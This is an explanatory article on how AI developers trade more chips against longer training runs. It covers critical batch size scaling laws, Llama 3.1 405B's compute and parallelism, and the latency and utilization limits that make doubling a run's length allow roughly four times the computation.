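# Training longer or adding chips: how to choose the length of an AI training run when parallelism runs out

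## Chips, time and the steps that must happen in order

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the model predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and software measures the error in its predictions and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A training run is this process from start to finish. The largest runs keep thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. A run's wall-clock time is the calendar time from its start to its end.

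Models generally improve as developers use more computation to train them. Developers can add computation by using more chips or by training for longer. Up to a point, twice as many chips finish the same work in about half the time. Beyond that point, extra chips no longer shorten the run, because some parts of training must happen one after another, and the developer can only train for longer. But hardware and training methods improve during a long run, so a developer who had started later, on better chips, might have had a better model by the time the long run ended.

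### The computation in a run

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is so many FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The total for a run is a product of four terms:

computation = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that the run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Large runs typically reach 30–50%, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it estimates the computation behind published models. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues say a run's computation can be calculated either by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the run's duration and utilization, or by counting the operations directly. Each method is a useful check on the other.

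NVIDIA lists the top speed of its H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres, as 1,979 teraFLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. A teraFLOP is 10¹² FLOP. According to a note on the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, that figure is "with sparsity", a mode that skips entries fixed at zero, and the speed without it is half as high, about 989 teraFLOP/s. At 40% utilization, one H100 therefore performs 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.

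Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That is about 1.1 million chip-days, so a single H100 would need some three thousand years. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used at full scale would need about 68 days, plus a little more for interruptions, since one failed GPU could force the whole job to restart. The team counted 466 interruptions in a 54-day stretch, and useful training filled somewhat over 90% of the elapsed time.

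Utilization depends on the number of chips. Each GPU sustained 430 teraFLOP/s in a cluster of 8,192 but only 400 in a cluster of 16,384, with the same amount of data in each step. Doubling the chips therefore made the whole cluster 1.86 times as fast.

That loss is mild, and nothing in the four-term product suggests a worse one. But 1.1 million H100s could not train Llama 3.1 405B in a day, even though the product implies they could, because training has steps that must happen in order.

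### Why the steps are serial

Text enters a model as tokens, fragments that average just under four characters of English in Llama 3's case. Developers group tokens into batches, and each training step processes one batch. The batch size is the number of tokens in it. During a step, the batch first passes forward through the model's layers (Llama 3.1 405B has 126), each of which multiplies the data by its own weights and sends the result to the next. The last layer's output is used to predict every token, and software compares these predictions with the actual text. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which shows which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and how steeply the error would fall. Finally, the weight update changes all the weights slightly at once.

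A training step cannot begin until the previous step has updated the weights, because its gradient depends on the new weights. If a second cluster processed the next batch early, it would have to use the old weights. Its gradient would then belong to the current step, and the two clusters together would have performed one step with a batch twice as large.

The Llama team began with batches of 4 million tokens, soon doubled them to 8 million, and doubled them again to 16 million after training on 2.87 trillion tokens. At those sizes, training on all 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 1.15 million steps, or one every five seconds over 68 days. Finishing in a day would require a step every 75 milliseconds, with each of the 1.1 million chips processing about fifteen tokens of the batch.

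### Sharing out the work inside a step

Much of the work within a training step can be divided among chips. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) distinguishes four methods, including data parallelism and tensor parallelism. In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups combine their gradients once per step, before the weight update. Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside a layer so that several chips perform one multiplication together. These chips must exchange results after every multiplication or two, so developers mostly use this method among chips connected by very fast links inside one server.

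Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different chips, and the data passes through them in order. If a whole batch went through a 16-stage pipeline in one piece, 15 stages would be idle at any moment, so developers split it into micro-batches that follow one another. Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks called experts. It places the experts on different chips, and a router sends each token to one or a few of them.

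Developers combine these methods, and multiplying their degrees gives the number of GPUs. For most of its training, Llama 3.1 405B used 8-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 128 data-parallel groups, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. Each of the 128 groups processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. The model is dense, meaning that every weight is used to process every token, so there were no experts to distribute.

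Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that there are only four ways to divide training across chips. A single matrix multiplication can be split only along the batch (data parallelism) or along the dimensions of the weight matrix (tensor parallelism). Any further division has to give different multiplications to different chips, either by layer (pipeline parallelism) or by expert (expert parallelism). Under all four methods, a later layer can't start on a token until the earlier layers have finished with it. Pipeline parallelism keeps more chips busy, but it doesn't get any token through the model sooner.

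A developer with chips to spare can therefore enlarge the batch or split the existing work into smaller pieces. The gradient is estimated from a sample of text, so a larger batch makes it more accurate, which allows a larger update at each step. While batches are small, doubling them nearly halves the number of steps. Past the critical batch size, the estimate is already accurate enough that additional tokens save fewer and fewer steps. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish et al., 2018) found critical sizes ranging from 20 for a small image model to over 10 million, and its method predicted them only to the order of magnitude. The critical size also tends to rise as a model improves. This fits Meta's practice of raising the batch size partway through training, although the team's own reasons were stability early on and efficiency later.

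Latency, the minimum time an operation or message takes however small it is, limits how finely the work can usefully be divided. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put it at about one microsecond for a single message over InfiniBand, a fast network between servers, and at about ten for the eight GPUs of one server to combine their results. On an A100, the H100's predecessor, they measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication. These delays hardly mattered in the large runs of the time, where a typical multiplication took 1 to 10 milliseconds. They begin to matter when steps become very short. Extra chips and cables add bandwidth, the amount of data a network can carry per second, but do not shorten these delays. Latency has also improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale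 Model Training*. It ultimately sets a limit, called the latency wall, on the size of a run that can finish in a given time, however many chips are used.

### How much computation a model needs

Counting operations gives a second route to the total. To process one token on the way forward, a model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which is two FLOP. The backward pass costs twice as much, because every matrix multiplication on the way forward gives rise to two on the way back: one for the gradient of the layer's weights and one for the gradient of its inputs, which the layer before it needs. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token:

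computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B, 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure that Meta reports. (For a mixture-of-experts model the count includes only the parameters that are active for a given token.)

A fixed amount of computation can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports a search for the best split using more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at a ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same computation as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion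 tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

With 20 tokens per parameter, computation comes to about 120 times the square of the number of parameters. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore means a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as many tokens. Unless the batch size also grows tenfold, the larger run needs more steps, and because they must happen one after another, it takes longer.

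Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, like others who calculate the limits of training runs, adopt the Chinchilla rule as a convention, and it deserves no more weight than a convention. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant only if extra parameters and extra tokens reduce the model's error at about the same rate. Two of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues tried closely support this, while the third has tokens growing somewhat faster than parameters. The rule also covers only how to get the lowest training error from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often prefer a smaller one that is cheaper to run, and train it far longer. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*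 (2026).

Even Llama 3.1 405B departs from the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Meta fitted scaling curves to its own data and estimated that the best model for its compute budget would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens. The final model was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter. Following the Chinchilla rule with the same compute would have meant about 560 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, with nearly a quarter fewer steps on the same batch schedule. Calculations that assume the rule are therefore likely to understate how many steps a developer will want.

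### From eight chips to sixteen thousand

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer, the design behind most later language models. They trained the base version, a translation model, on 8 GPUs in 12 hours. Epoch AI contrasts that with Llama 3.1 405B, which took around 16,000 GPUs and about two months. Both teams published enough detail to compare the runs term by term.

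| | Transformer (base), 2017 | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 | 16,384 | about 2,000 times |
| Speed achieved per chip | 9.5 teraFLOP/s | 400 teraFLOP/s | about 40 times |
| Time | 12 hours | about 68 days of computing | about 135 times |
| Total computation | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | over 11 million times |
| Tokens per batch | about 50,000 | 16 million at full size | about 320 times |
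| Training steps | 100,000 | about 1.15 million | about 11 times |

The speed row is the least certain. Vaswani and colleagues calculated their total by multiplying training time, chip count and an estimate of sustained speed. That estimate was probably too high, since their total for the larger Transformer was 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while Epoch AI counted operations and got about 7 × 10¹⁸.

The last two rows show that most of the additional chips were used to process larger batches. Batch size grew about 320-fold, while the number of steps grew only about elevenfold. If the batch had stayed at 50,000 tokens, Llama's training text would have required over 300 million steps, which would have taken four years at the Transformer's 0.4 seconds per step. Larger batches made the two-month run possible, but a developer can keep using them to shorten training only until they reach the critical batch size.

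Across the field, developers have both added chips and trained for longer. Epoch AI finds that, among the largest models since 2018, the number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and hardware speed 1.41-fold, while total training computation grew a little over fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, longer runs accounted for about a third of that growth.

A developer planning the next run first has to work out how large a batch can get before it stops saving steps, and how short the network allows each step to be. These limits determine how many chips can usefully work at once, and therefore how long the run must take to perform the computation the developer wants. The developer then has to decide whether a run that long is worthwhile, which depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve in the meantime. If the optimal run is shorter than the limits require,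 the developer has to settle for less computation.

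## How many chips it takes to save time as batches grow

Developers use extra chips mainly to process larger batches. Past the critical batch size, each increase in batch size saves fewer steps. The run still gets shorter, but it processes more tokens to reach the same result, and the extra computation needed to save each additional hour rises with the batch size.

### The price of a shorter run

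*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* derives this price from the noise in the gradient. The gradient from a batch equals the true gradient plus sampling noise, and the variance of the noise falls in proportion to the batch size. Suppose the developer always picks the best step size for the batch. The expected fall in the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) from one step is then

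progress per step = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + Mcrit/M)

where M is the batch size and Mcrit is the critical batch size. A noiseless gradient would give the greatest possible progress, and a batch of the critical size gives half of it.

If the same fraction holds throughout a run, the number of steps K needed to reach a given loss is

K = Kmin × (1 + Mcrit/M)

where Kmin is the number of steps that an unlimited batch would need. The number of tokens D is steps times batch size, which works out as

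D = Dmin × (1 + M/Mcrit)

where Dmin is the fewest tokens that could reach the same loss, and Mcrit equals Dmin/Kmin. Multiplying the two excesses makes the batch size cancel out:

(K/Kmin − 1) × (D/Dmin − 1) = 1

At the critical batch size both brackets equal 1, so the run needs twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum tokens. The table shows what happens at other sizes. It assumes that each chip handles a fixed number of tokens per step, so that chips grow in proportion to the batch, and that every step takes equally long. (Communication delay eventually breaks the second assumption.)

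| Batch size and chips, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Tokens, relative to minimum | Time, relative to critical | Computation, relative to critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.5 | Unlimited |

Raising the batch size from the critical size to four times that size takes four times the chips, cuts the training time by 37.5% and uses 2.5 times the computation. Lowering it from the critical size to a quarter of that size makes the run 2.5 times as long and uses 37.5% less computation. However many chips are added, the run takes at least half as long as it does at the critical size.

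The two formulas also imply that when the batch is x times the critical size, saving another 1% of the time takes about x% more computation. At a fifth of the critical size, that is 0.2% more, which most developers would gladly accept, but at ten times the critical size it is 10% more.

The derivation considers only the improvement from the next step and assumes a well-tuned learning rate, so it needed testing on full runs. The original experiments covered image models, game-playing agents and a small language model of an older type. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) tested the relation on Transformers of 111 million to 1.7 billion parameters and found that it fitted well at every size, except that very small batches did worse than the formula predicts.

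### How the critical batch size grows

The relation is useful for planning only if the developer knows the critical batch size in advance. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) measured it for five models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each on web text with batches of 64 to 16,384 sequences, each 512 tokens long, and counted the steps needed to reach a common target loss. They kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights over recent steps, so they did not have to fix the length of a run beforehand.

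Their definition of "critical" is stricter than the earlier one. It is the batch size at which a run needs 20% more steps, and so 20% more tokens, than under perfect scaling. In the table, that is a batch of about 0.2 times the critical size as defined above.

The smallest model reached that point at about 380,000 tokens per batch and the largest at about 1.3 million. The largest model had also trained on fourteen times as much text, so either its size or its data could explain the difference. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues held the text at about 3 billion tokens for models of different sizes, and set each model's target at the loss it had reached by that point. The critical batch size hardly changed. Then they held the model at 302 million parameters and varied the amount of text, and the critical batch size rose about as much as before. It therefore depends mainly on the number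 of training tokens. Their fit is

critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

The batch size in this formula is in sequences of 512 tokens. The paper says D is in billions of tokens, but the formula gives the paper's own forecasts, such as 2,833 sequences for 30 billion tokens, only if D is in millions. Later papers have mistakenly measured both the batch size and D in tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for example, did this when setting its batch sizes, but then subtracted 20% and rounded down to a power of two, which roughly cancelled the error.

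For a run on 15 trillion tokens, close to the size of Llama 3.1 405B's training set, the formula with D in millions gives a batch of about 54,000 sequences, or 28 million tokens, and the run would take about 540,000 steps. If D and the batch size are both in tokens, the formula gives 36 million tokens per batch and 420,000 steps. The first reading fits the measurements better. Zhang and colleagues measured about 710,000 tokens per batch for the 302-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens. The first reading also gives about 710,000, while the second gives about 910,000.

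Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, reached a similar law by a different method. They trained around 400 models of up to 3.3 billion parameters. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against training tokens and used it to estimate the tokens needed to reach a target loss. They then fitted the steps-tokens relation to these estimates. Their critical batch size grows as D^0.462, where D is the minimum number of tokens. When D is 15 trillion, it is about 118 million tokens per batch on the looser definition, at which a run needs twice the minimum tokens. A fifth of that is 24 million, close to the 28 million from Zhang and colleagues.

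This agreement is good evidence for the exponent, since the two teams used different text, sequence lengths and learning-rate schedules. It is weaker evidence about runs on 15 trillion tokens. The longest runs in Zhang and colleagues' study used about 25 billion tokens, so the calculation extrapolates their law 600-fold. Bergsma and colleagues compared several batch sizes on up to about 140 billion tokens, which still requires extrapolating more than 100-fold. Their exponent also rose to about 0.5 when they fitted all their measurements. In a 100-fold extrapolation, that difference alone changes the predicted batch size by around a quarter.

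Zhang and colleagues' paper also gives laws for overheads of 10% and 50%, which show the problem more directly. At 15 trillion tokens, the 10% law gives a batch of 29 million tokens and the 50% law gives 22 million. These cannot both be right, because a batch that wastes more computation has to be larger. The figure of 28 million is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

With an exponent near 0.47, a tenfold increase in training tokens raises the critical batch size about threefold and the number of steps about 3.4-fold. Under the Chinchilla rule, ten times as many tokens corresponds to a hundred times as much computation. Larger runs can therefore make good use of more chips, but they still need more sequential steps.

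### How the limit changes during a run

These laws give one batch size for a whole run, although the useful size changes as the model learns. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the useful size at successive points in the training of OLMo 1B and 7B, two open models from the Allen Institute for AI. From each saved copy of a model, they continued training with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens and took the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss from smaller ones. The useful size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. It changed in much the same way for both models, which again suggests that model size has little effect on it.

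The levelling-off is hard to reconcile with a law in which the critical batch size keeps growing with the square root of the data. A critical batch size that grows during training does have a higher average over a longer run, but Merrill and colleagues could not say whether their curve would produce the growth that the other two teams found. If the useful batch stayed at 17 million tokens, a run on 15 trillion tokens would take about 890,000 steps instead of 540,000.

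*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* estimates the critical batch size from the noise in the gradient, which avoids the cost of many training runs. When tested on the OLMo models, this estimate was several orders of magnitude too low. The steps-tokens relation does not depend on the estimate, since a developer can fit it directly to training runs, but the developer has to pay for those runs.

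Because the useful batch size starts small, Merrill and colleagues tried increasing the batch during training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens, starting with 1,024 documents per batch and doubling that number twice. Two comparison runs used fixed batches of 1,024 and 4,096 documents. All three runs then trained on another 50 billion tokens while the learning rate fell to zero.

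| Batch size | Final training loss | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 documents throughout | 2.549 | – |
| Rising from 1,024 to 4,096 | 2.543 | 43% |
| 4,096 documents throughout | 2.551 | 75% |

The growing batch had the lowest loss, and Merrill and colleagues recommend it. A developer short of time might prefer the large fixed batch, which saved far more steps and ended with a loss only about 0.007 higher. But the large fixed batch was somewhat worse at predicting the correct answers to test questions. With one run of each kind, such small differences could be due to chance.

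### What more chips would have done for Llama 3.1 405B

The relation and the scaling law together give a rough estimate of how many chips it would take to finish a real run sooner. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly with batches of 16 million tokens on 16,384 chips, and the computing took about 68 days. Suppose the critical batch size was 118 million tokens, as the law from Bergsma and colleagues suggests, and every step still took five seconds.

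With twice the chips and twice the batch size, the run would have taken about 38 days and 12% more computation. With ten times the chips, about 164,000, it would have taken about 14 days and twice the computation. Even with unlimited chips, it would have taken about 8 days, or over 14 days if the true critical batch size were half as large.

Meta could thus have trained faster at a modest extra cost if it had had the chips. The tenfold version would also have needed about 32 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. A developer without that much text would have to repeat some of it, which changes the calculation.

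The 8 days are a limit on what larger batches can achieve. Some of the extra chips could instead shorten each step by splitting its work more finely, until latency prevents any further reduction.

### Separate terms for batch size and steps

The steps-tokens relation has a known flaw. Its formula for tokens implies that a smaller batch always needs fewer of them, but in real runs a batch can be too small. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens with different batch sizes, tuning the weight decay (a setting that keeps the weights small) for each. The best loss, 2.563, came from batches of 252 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The loss was 2.579 with 63 sequences and 2.637 with 2,016.

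Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposes a formula that allows for this. It has separate terms for the number of parameters N, the batch size M in tokens and the number of steps K:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited resources, and the other letters are constants to fit. Schaipp fitted them to 246 published training results from models of 59 million to 1.07 billion parameters, with batches of 32,000 to 4.2 million tokens. The result was

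loss = 12.6/N^0.132 + 4.9/M^0.139 + 4.27/K^0.182

with E practically zero.

If the number of tokens, D, is fixed, a larger batch means fewer steps. The batch term then falls while the steps term rises, so the best batch lies in between. Minimising their sum gives a best batch of 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens, whatever the size of the model. For 15 trillion tokens this is about 19 million, not far from Meta's 16 million. The corresponding law from Bergsma and colleagues has a lower exponent, 0.383, and gives only 7 million, so the best batch for a very large run remains uncertain. The choice doesn't have to be exact, because according to Schaipp the batch sizes that waste at most 5% of the computation span roughly a factor of four.

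Chips cannot fully replace time, because an unlimited batch removes the formula's batch term but leaves the steps term unchanged. Only more steps can reduce that term, and halving it takes 45 times as many.

For a run of 100,000 steps with batches of 1 million tokens, well inside the range of the data, the steps term is 0.525 and the batch term is 0.718. Cutting the run to a third of its steps raises the steps term to 0.642. To keep the same loss, the batch term has to fall to 0.602, which takes batches of about 3.6 million tokens. The run then processes 119 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. A developer would need 3.6 times the chips and 19% more computation to finish in a third of the time.

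With the critical batch size from Bergsma and colleagues, the older relation gives about 22% extra computation for the same saving. The two formulas come from different experiments and have different shapes, so their agreement is reassuring for moderate changes in batch size.

The two formulas disagree about how many steps this run would need with an unlimited batch. The older relation implies about 8,200, while the three-term formula implies only about 900. The experiments did not test any batch size close to that extreme, and Schaipp cautions that the formula predicts the best batch size much better than it predicts the loss at other sizes. A fitted E of zero is also implausible, because no model can predict text perfectly. There is clearly a minimum number of steps, but these fits do not establish how large it is.

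The formula takes fewer training runs to fit than earlier laws for the best batch size, because it also uses runs with poor batch sizes. Schaipp recovered nearly the same law with 28% of the runs, using two randomly chosen batch sizes for each combination of model and data. A developer could measure this trade-off on its own models and text before a large run, although each batch size would still need its own search for a good learning rate.

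### Smaller models can use more chips

A developer can also change the model's size. Many combinations of model size and amount of training text reach the same loss, and smaller models need more text. Since the critical batch size grows with the amount of text, a smaller model can use larger batches. It also needs less computation per token, so the same number of chips can finish a step sooner.

Bergsma and colleagues calculated the fastest way to reach a loss of 2.6 with models of 150 million to 2.1 billion parameters. They assumed that training time is proportional to total computation divided by batch size. With no time pressure, about 20 tokens per parameter was best, matching the Chinchilla rule. For faster runs, a smaller model trained on more tokens per parameter was often best. Fewer than 20 tokens per parameter was never best. In their actual runs with large batches, a 266-million-parameter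 model at 80 tokens per parameter took less time and computation than a 610-million-parameter model at 20.

The answer depends on how the chips share the work. If a developer could split a large model so finely that its steps took no longer than a small model's, training time would depend only on the number of steps, and large models trained on relatively little text would be the fastest. No developer can split a model that far, because its layers have to run in order, so real runs fall between the two cases.

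### Whether a better optimizer raises the limit

All these measurements depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a weight update. Most used Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale each weight's update using running averages of recent gradients. An optimizer that made more progress per step with a nearly noiseless gradient would lower the minimum number of steps and make larger batches worthwhile.

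Optimizer settings have some effect on training with large batches. Zhang and colleagues varied Adam's momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one. Momentum made little difference with batches of 64 sequences, but training without it fell further behind each time the batch size doubled.

An earlier attempt to use larger batches shows how hard it is to tell whether an optimizer raised the limit on efficient batch size or the batches were still below it. The developers of LAMB, an optimizer for large batches, cut the training time of BERT, a 2018 language model, from three days to 76 minutes using batches of about 4 million tokens, up from 65,000. Bergsma and colleagues point out that their own law gives a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for a run of that length, so 4 million was still in the efficient range. When the LAMB team doubled its batches from 8.4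 million to 16.8 million tokens, training got no faster. LAMB may have made large batches stable without raising the limit.

Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a more promising candidate. Schaipp cites 2025 results from the company Essential AI as evidence that Muon allows larger batches, but leaves open how it would change the constants in the three-term formula. Taking fewer steps also saves time only if each step doesn't get much longer, and Muon adds matrix multiplications to every weight update. This extra work depends on the size of the weight matrices, not the batch, so it takes up a large share of a step when batches are small, as on a single chip, but a small share in the large-batch runs where a higher limit would be most useful.

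## How much more computation a longer run allows

Delays inside and between chips set a minimum time for each training step, so a run of a given length can fit only a limited number of steps, even with the best batch size and optimizer and however many chips it uses. A longer run can fit more steps and also train a larger model at each step, so doubling the time allows roughly four times the computation.

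Testing these limits directly would take millions of GPUs, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated them from a simplified model of a Transformer.

### The shortest possible step

In the simplified model, each layer has two matrix multiplications that must happen in order. With one pass forward and one back, a step contains four times as many sequential multiplications as the model has layers. (The backward pass also computes gradients for the weights, but this work does not hold up the next layer.) For each multiplication and the exchange of results between chips, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a minimum delay of 9 microseconds, twice what they measured for a multiplication alone. The shortest possible step therefore lasts

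4 × layers × delay

Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with N parameters trains on 20 × N tokens, which takes 20 × N ÷ batch steps. All of them have to fit into the run:

(20 × N ÷ batch) × (4 × layers × delay) ≤ time

Rearranging gives the largest model that can finish:

N ≤ (time × batch) ÷ (80 × layers × delay)

Epoch AI applies this to a three-month run of a model with 120 layers, using batches of 4 million tokens, the size used to train GPT-3. The shortest step is 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds, so three months allows about 1.8 billion steps. Those steps process about 7 quadrillion tokens, enough to train a model of roughly 400 trillion parameters. That training takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, the latency wall for a three-month run.

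Llama 3.1 405B was far from this limit. Its 126 layers would make the shortest possible step 4.5 milliseconds, and Meta's steps took about five seconds. At 4.5 milliseconds each, all 1.15 million steps would take less than an hour and a half. But Meta would have needed more than seven million H100s, even at their full listed speed, to do the arithmetic that fast.

The formula somewhat overestimates the possible computation. It treats attention, the part of a layer that relates tokens to one another, as running at the same time as the layer's other multiplications. A model that runs them one after the other has about twice as many sequential operations, which halves the largest possible N and cuts the computation to a quarter. Epoch AI also notes that one common method of combining results across servers takes longer as the number of servers grows, although a different network layout could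 avoid this.

### Where chips start waiting for data

Long before a run reaches the latency wall, its chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data. If a server with eight H100s holds a square block of a layer's weight matrix, the arithmetic it does for each token grows with the block's area, while the results it exchanges with other servers grow only with the block's width. Cutting the matrix into smaller blocks to use more servers therefore reduces each server's arithmetic faster than its communication. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the network becomes the bottleneck once a block is less than about 26,000 weights wide.

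Memory sets a minimum on how many tokens a server processes at a time. For each group of tokens, the server has to read and rewrite a running total of the gradient for every weight in its block. With fewer than about 590 tokens in a group, the reading and rewriting takes longer than the arithmetic.

These two minimum sizes determine how many chips can work efficiently on one model:

number of chips ∝ (batch × N) ÷ layers

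A larger model or a larger batch allows more chips to work in parallel, because there are more weights or tokens to divide among them. Adding layers reduces the number of chips, because a deeper pipeline requires splitting the batch into more, smaller pieces. For a three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, the full formula gives a model of about 13 trillion parameters trained on about 2.5 million H100s, using 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in total.

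Erdil and Schneider-Joseph checked this with a more detailed simulation that searched for the fastest way to divide each run among the chips. They set the utilization limit where utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For dense models on H100s, the simulation also gave 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The limit for the older A100 was slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸, because the H100's arithmetic speed had improved more than its memory and network connections. The limit for mixture-of-experts models on H100s was 7 × 10²⁸, assuming that the useful batch size grows with the square root of the number of experts.

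A developer can exceed the utilization limit by accepting lower utilization. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times the chips would make the cluster about five times as fast. At the latency wall, adding chips would not make the cluster any faster.

### Why twice the time allows four times the computation

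If a developer at the utilization limit extends a run from three months to six, keeping the batch size and number of layers the same, the run can process twice as many tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, that is the right number of tokens for a model twice as large. The larger model can keep twice as many chips busy, so over twice the time the run can perform four times the computation.

The latency wall moves in the same way. The shortest step still takes 4.3 milliseconds, so a six-month run fits twice as many steps, and each step trains a model twice as large. Both limits therefore grow with the square of the run's length in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas.

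| Run length | Computation relative to three months | Utilization limit (dense model, H100s) | H100s working at that limit | Latency wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.5 million | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 6 months | 4 | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5 million | 8 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 9 months | 9 | 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 7.5 million | 1.8 × 10³² FLOP |
| 12 months | 16 | 3.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 10 million | 3.2 × 10³² FLOP |

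Well below these limits, time and chips can replace each other, so a developer can do the same work with half the chips in six months instead of three. At the limit, a developer who wants more computation has to lengthen the run, and also needs more chips to take full advantage of the extra time. If the number of chips stays at 2.5 million, doubling the run's length only doubles the computation.

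### How much longer a larger run has to take

The same relation shows how the minimum length of a run grows with its computation when chips are unlimited. With a fixed batch size, the number of steps is proportional to the number of tokens, which grows with the square root of computation. A run with a hundred times the computation therefore takes ten times as many steps.

If batch size grows with the critical batch size, as tokens to the power 0.47, the number of steps increases only about 3.4-fold. But larger models usually have more layers, which makes every step longer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that the number of layers in the models trained by Hoffmann and colleagues grew roughly as N to the power 0.27. At that rate, a model ten times as large would have 1.9 times the layers, and the whole run would take at least 6.3 times as long.

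The square law is exact only when batch size and depth grow at the same rate, because both limits depend on the ratio between them. An appendix to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper gives the general case. If batch size grows as computation to the power a and depth as computation to the power c, the limits grow as

time^(2 ÷ (1 − 2(a − c)))

The table applies this to several assumptions about batch size. Every row except the second has depth growing as N to the power 0.27.

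| Growth of batch size | Power of time | Limit after doubling the time | Time needed for 100 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 3 times | 19 times |
| Same rate as depth | 2 | 4 times | 10 times |
| Computation^(1/6) | 2.1 | 4.4 times | 8.6 times |
| Tokens^0.47 | 2.5 | 5.7 times | 6.3 times |
| Computation^0.33 | 3.2 | 9.5 times | 4.1 times |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use the power 1/6 in their main simulation. They derive it from the idea that a better model needs a larger sample to show how it can still improve. The power 0.33 comes from measurements by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Even if batch size doesn't grow, doubling the time triples the limit, so it is fairly safe to conclude that extra time brings a more than proportional gain.

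Developers at the limit of parallelism would have to extend their runs quickly to keep up with recent growth. Training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Under the square law, two more years of that growth would lengthen a three-month run to fifteen months.

### How far the limits could move

The size of the limits is much less certain than how they grow with the length of the run. The limits depend on the square of each of the batch size, the number of layers and the delay, so an error of a factor of three in any of them changes the result about ninefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust their estimates only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

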